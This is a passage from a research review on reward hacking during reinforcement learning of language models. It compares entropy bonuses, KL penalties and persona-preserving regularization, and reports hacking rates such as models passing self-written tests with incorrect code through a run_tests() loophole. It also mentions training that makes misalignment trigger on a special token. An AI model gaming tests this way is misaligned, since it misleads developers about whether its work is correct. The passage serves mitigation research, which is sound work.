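Geodesic Research, which worked on alignment pretraining before OpenAI did, argues that developers should still try to shape the checkpoint that enters reinforcement learning, because misaligned habits may be hard to remove later. It wants training data that keeps a model from trying misaligned reasoning. To test such data, it plans to train large open models on it, mostly the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, and then apply reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. It acknowledges that nobody has seriously tested how much this approach can achieve.

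So far, researchers have measured misalignment, not the rate of reward hacking. O'Brien, of the Geodesic team, writes that alignment pretraining did not prevent misalignment caused by later fine-tuning on risky advice, and describes follow-up results as "modestly positive". Young and colleagues trained Nemotron on documents that describe AIs as misaligned only when a special token is present, and report that this made misalignment generalize selectively.

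### Entropy bonuses and temperature

If variety reduces hacking by keeping honest alternatives available to a policy, adding variety during training might help. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* with an entropy bonus, which raises the reward for responses to which the policy assigns low probability. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using a learned reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the results with reference summaries.

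At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models quickly overoptimized whatever the size of the bonus, which means they optimized the reward model's score at the expense of the summaries. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting policy, but it did about as well without a bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to improve with any of the six bonus settings, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. It trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with a KL penalty instead of the bonus.

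The entropy bonus fell over time in stable runs and rose in overoptimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and so pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus increases when the policy drifts towards responses to which it assigns low probability. When they penalized entropy instead of rewarding it, the smallest model no longer overoptimized at 10⁻⁶, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did.

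The experiments ran each setting only once, so the comparison between model sizes is uncertain. They also changed entropy during training rather than in the starting policy. The results are evidence against the idea that general uncertainty protects against reward hacking, but they do not show that starting with a variety of honest solutions is useless.

No one seems to have varied the sampling temperature during training and counted the exploits. Khalifa and colleagues changed the temperature only when they tested finished models. The change affected the model that had seen hacks during fine-tuning more than the one that learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning concentrates the policy on one stereotyped hack. No one seems to have applied diversity-preserving preference tuning and then trained on a reward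 with a known loophole, either.

### KL penalties, hacking and accuracy

KL penalties have better evidence. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode exercises with the run_tests() loophole. Each run made 200 updates with 256 responses per update, under a system prompt that described the model as an expert Python programmer. They compared four methods:

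- GRPO without a KL penalty.
- GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, weighted at 0.05.
- Inoculation prompting, which trains the model under a prompt that describes the loophole and permits its use.
- Persona-preserving regularization (PPR), which applies a KL penalty, also weighted at 0.05, only to the responses the model would give without a system prompt.

PPR lets the model change under the training prompt as long as its default behaviour stays the same. The table gives averages on exercises the models had not trained on. A hack here is an incorrect solution that passes a test the model wrote itself.

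| Method | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Hacking, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| PPR | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

Both KL penalties nearly eliminated hacking, and PPR kept more of the gain in accuracy. The difference in accuracy is uncertain, because GRPO's accuracy under the programmer prompt had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Zhao and colleagues also report only one weight for the ordinary penalty, and a smaller weight might have preserved more accuracy. PPR kept hacking at or below 0.7% under ordinary prompts at every weight they tried from 0.01 to 1, though larger weights lowered accuracy.

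A penalty on answers generated without a system prompt prevents hacking under a different prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty makes exploits rarer in every context, so reinforcement learning has fewer chances to reward one. Their fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. When they trained the model directly on examples of hacks, so that it did not have to discover them, a similar penalty reduced hacking under other prompts from 70% to 11% but left it at 74% under the training prompt.

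The policy might still learn the exploit in a longer run. At the KL-regularized optimum, the odds of a passing response relative to a failing one rise by a factor of e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in reward and λ is the penalty weight. After GRPO's normalization, d is at least 2 for a pass-or-fail reward. With λ at 0.05, the factor is at least e^40, so failures should almost vanish. Yet after training with the ordinary penalty, about 60% of responses to new exercises still failed. Even allowing for the exercises being new, such a high failure rate suggests that the policy was still far from the optimum.

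A KL penalty can also preserve exploits that training would otherwise remove. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, so they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the test accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses.

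When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty lowered the share of exploits to 2.5%, and accuracy reached about 98%. With a KL penalty of weight 0.3, the share stayed at its starting level and accuracy reached only 82%. Preserving the starting ratio of exploits to correct answers helps only if training would otherwise have raised it.

Training improved the ratio in this case because the problems share parameters. When a wrong answer is rejected on one problem, the update also makes that answer less likely on the others. If the same wrong answer is accepted on all 64 problems, no such update occurs. In that case, at one learning rate, the share of wrong answers among accepted responses rose by 60 percentage points. A fake run_tests() also works on every exercise, which may be why a KL penalty was more useful to Zhao and colleagues.

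Li and colleagues also derive a rough condition for when a wrong answer becomes more common. Suppose the answer is equally likely on every problem. Shared parameters then tend to favor it over the correct answer when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. An exploit that works on 30% of problems would therefore lose ground at a pass rate of 50% and gain ground at 20%. Narrowing the policy could cause such a drop in pass rate if it removes honest solutions to hard problems. The condition covers only one of several influences on the outcome, and they have not tested it on a large model.

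### Removing exploits but keeping honest variety

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a KL penalty as controlling how far a policy moves from its starting point but not in which direction, so the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. When the researchers strengthened the penalty in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the policy stayed closer to its starting point but explored less. Their method suppresses only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable, and it reached a higher peak in true reward.

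*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also studies an alternative to a uniform KL penalty. Without regularization, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model focused too much on a reward for formatting, which hurt its accuracy on math problems. Gradient regularization prevented this. These two methods act during training, so their results do not show how best to prepare a starting policy.

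Hacking stayed near zero when Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from their fine-tuning data, which is the clearest evidence for a targeted change to the starting policy. This worked because the researchers could identify the hacks and the model rarely produced any without those examples. If a judge has other flaws, making one exploit rarer may only let another take its place, as sometimes happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit in the reward.

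Developers who can fix only some exploits should probably start with those that work on many problems. Li and colleagues compared two ways of correcting the same number of errors in a test. Correcting the one wrong answer that passed on every problem led to 99% accuracy, while correcting wrong answers that each passed on one problem led to 91%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points.

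Nobody seems to have compared broad and targeted narrowing directly, but existing methods would allow it. Researchers could add a chosen number of exploits to the fine-tuning data, as Lyu and colleagues did, and vary the number of honest solutions per problem, as Zhou and Li did. The resulting policies would have the same propensity to hack but different numbers of honest strategies. If competition from honest strategies delays hacking, the policies with fewer of them should hack sooner. If they don't, the case for narrowing would depend only on how much rarer it makes the exploit.
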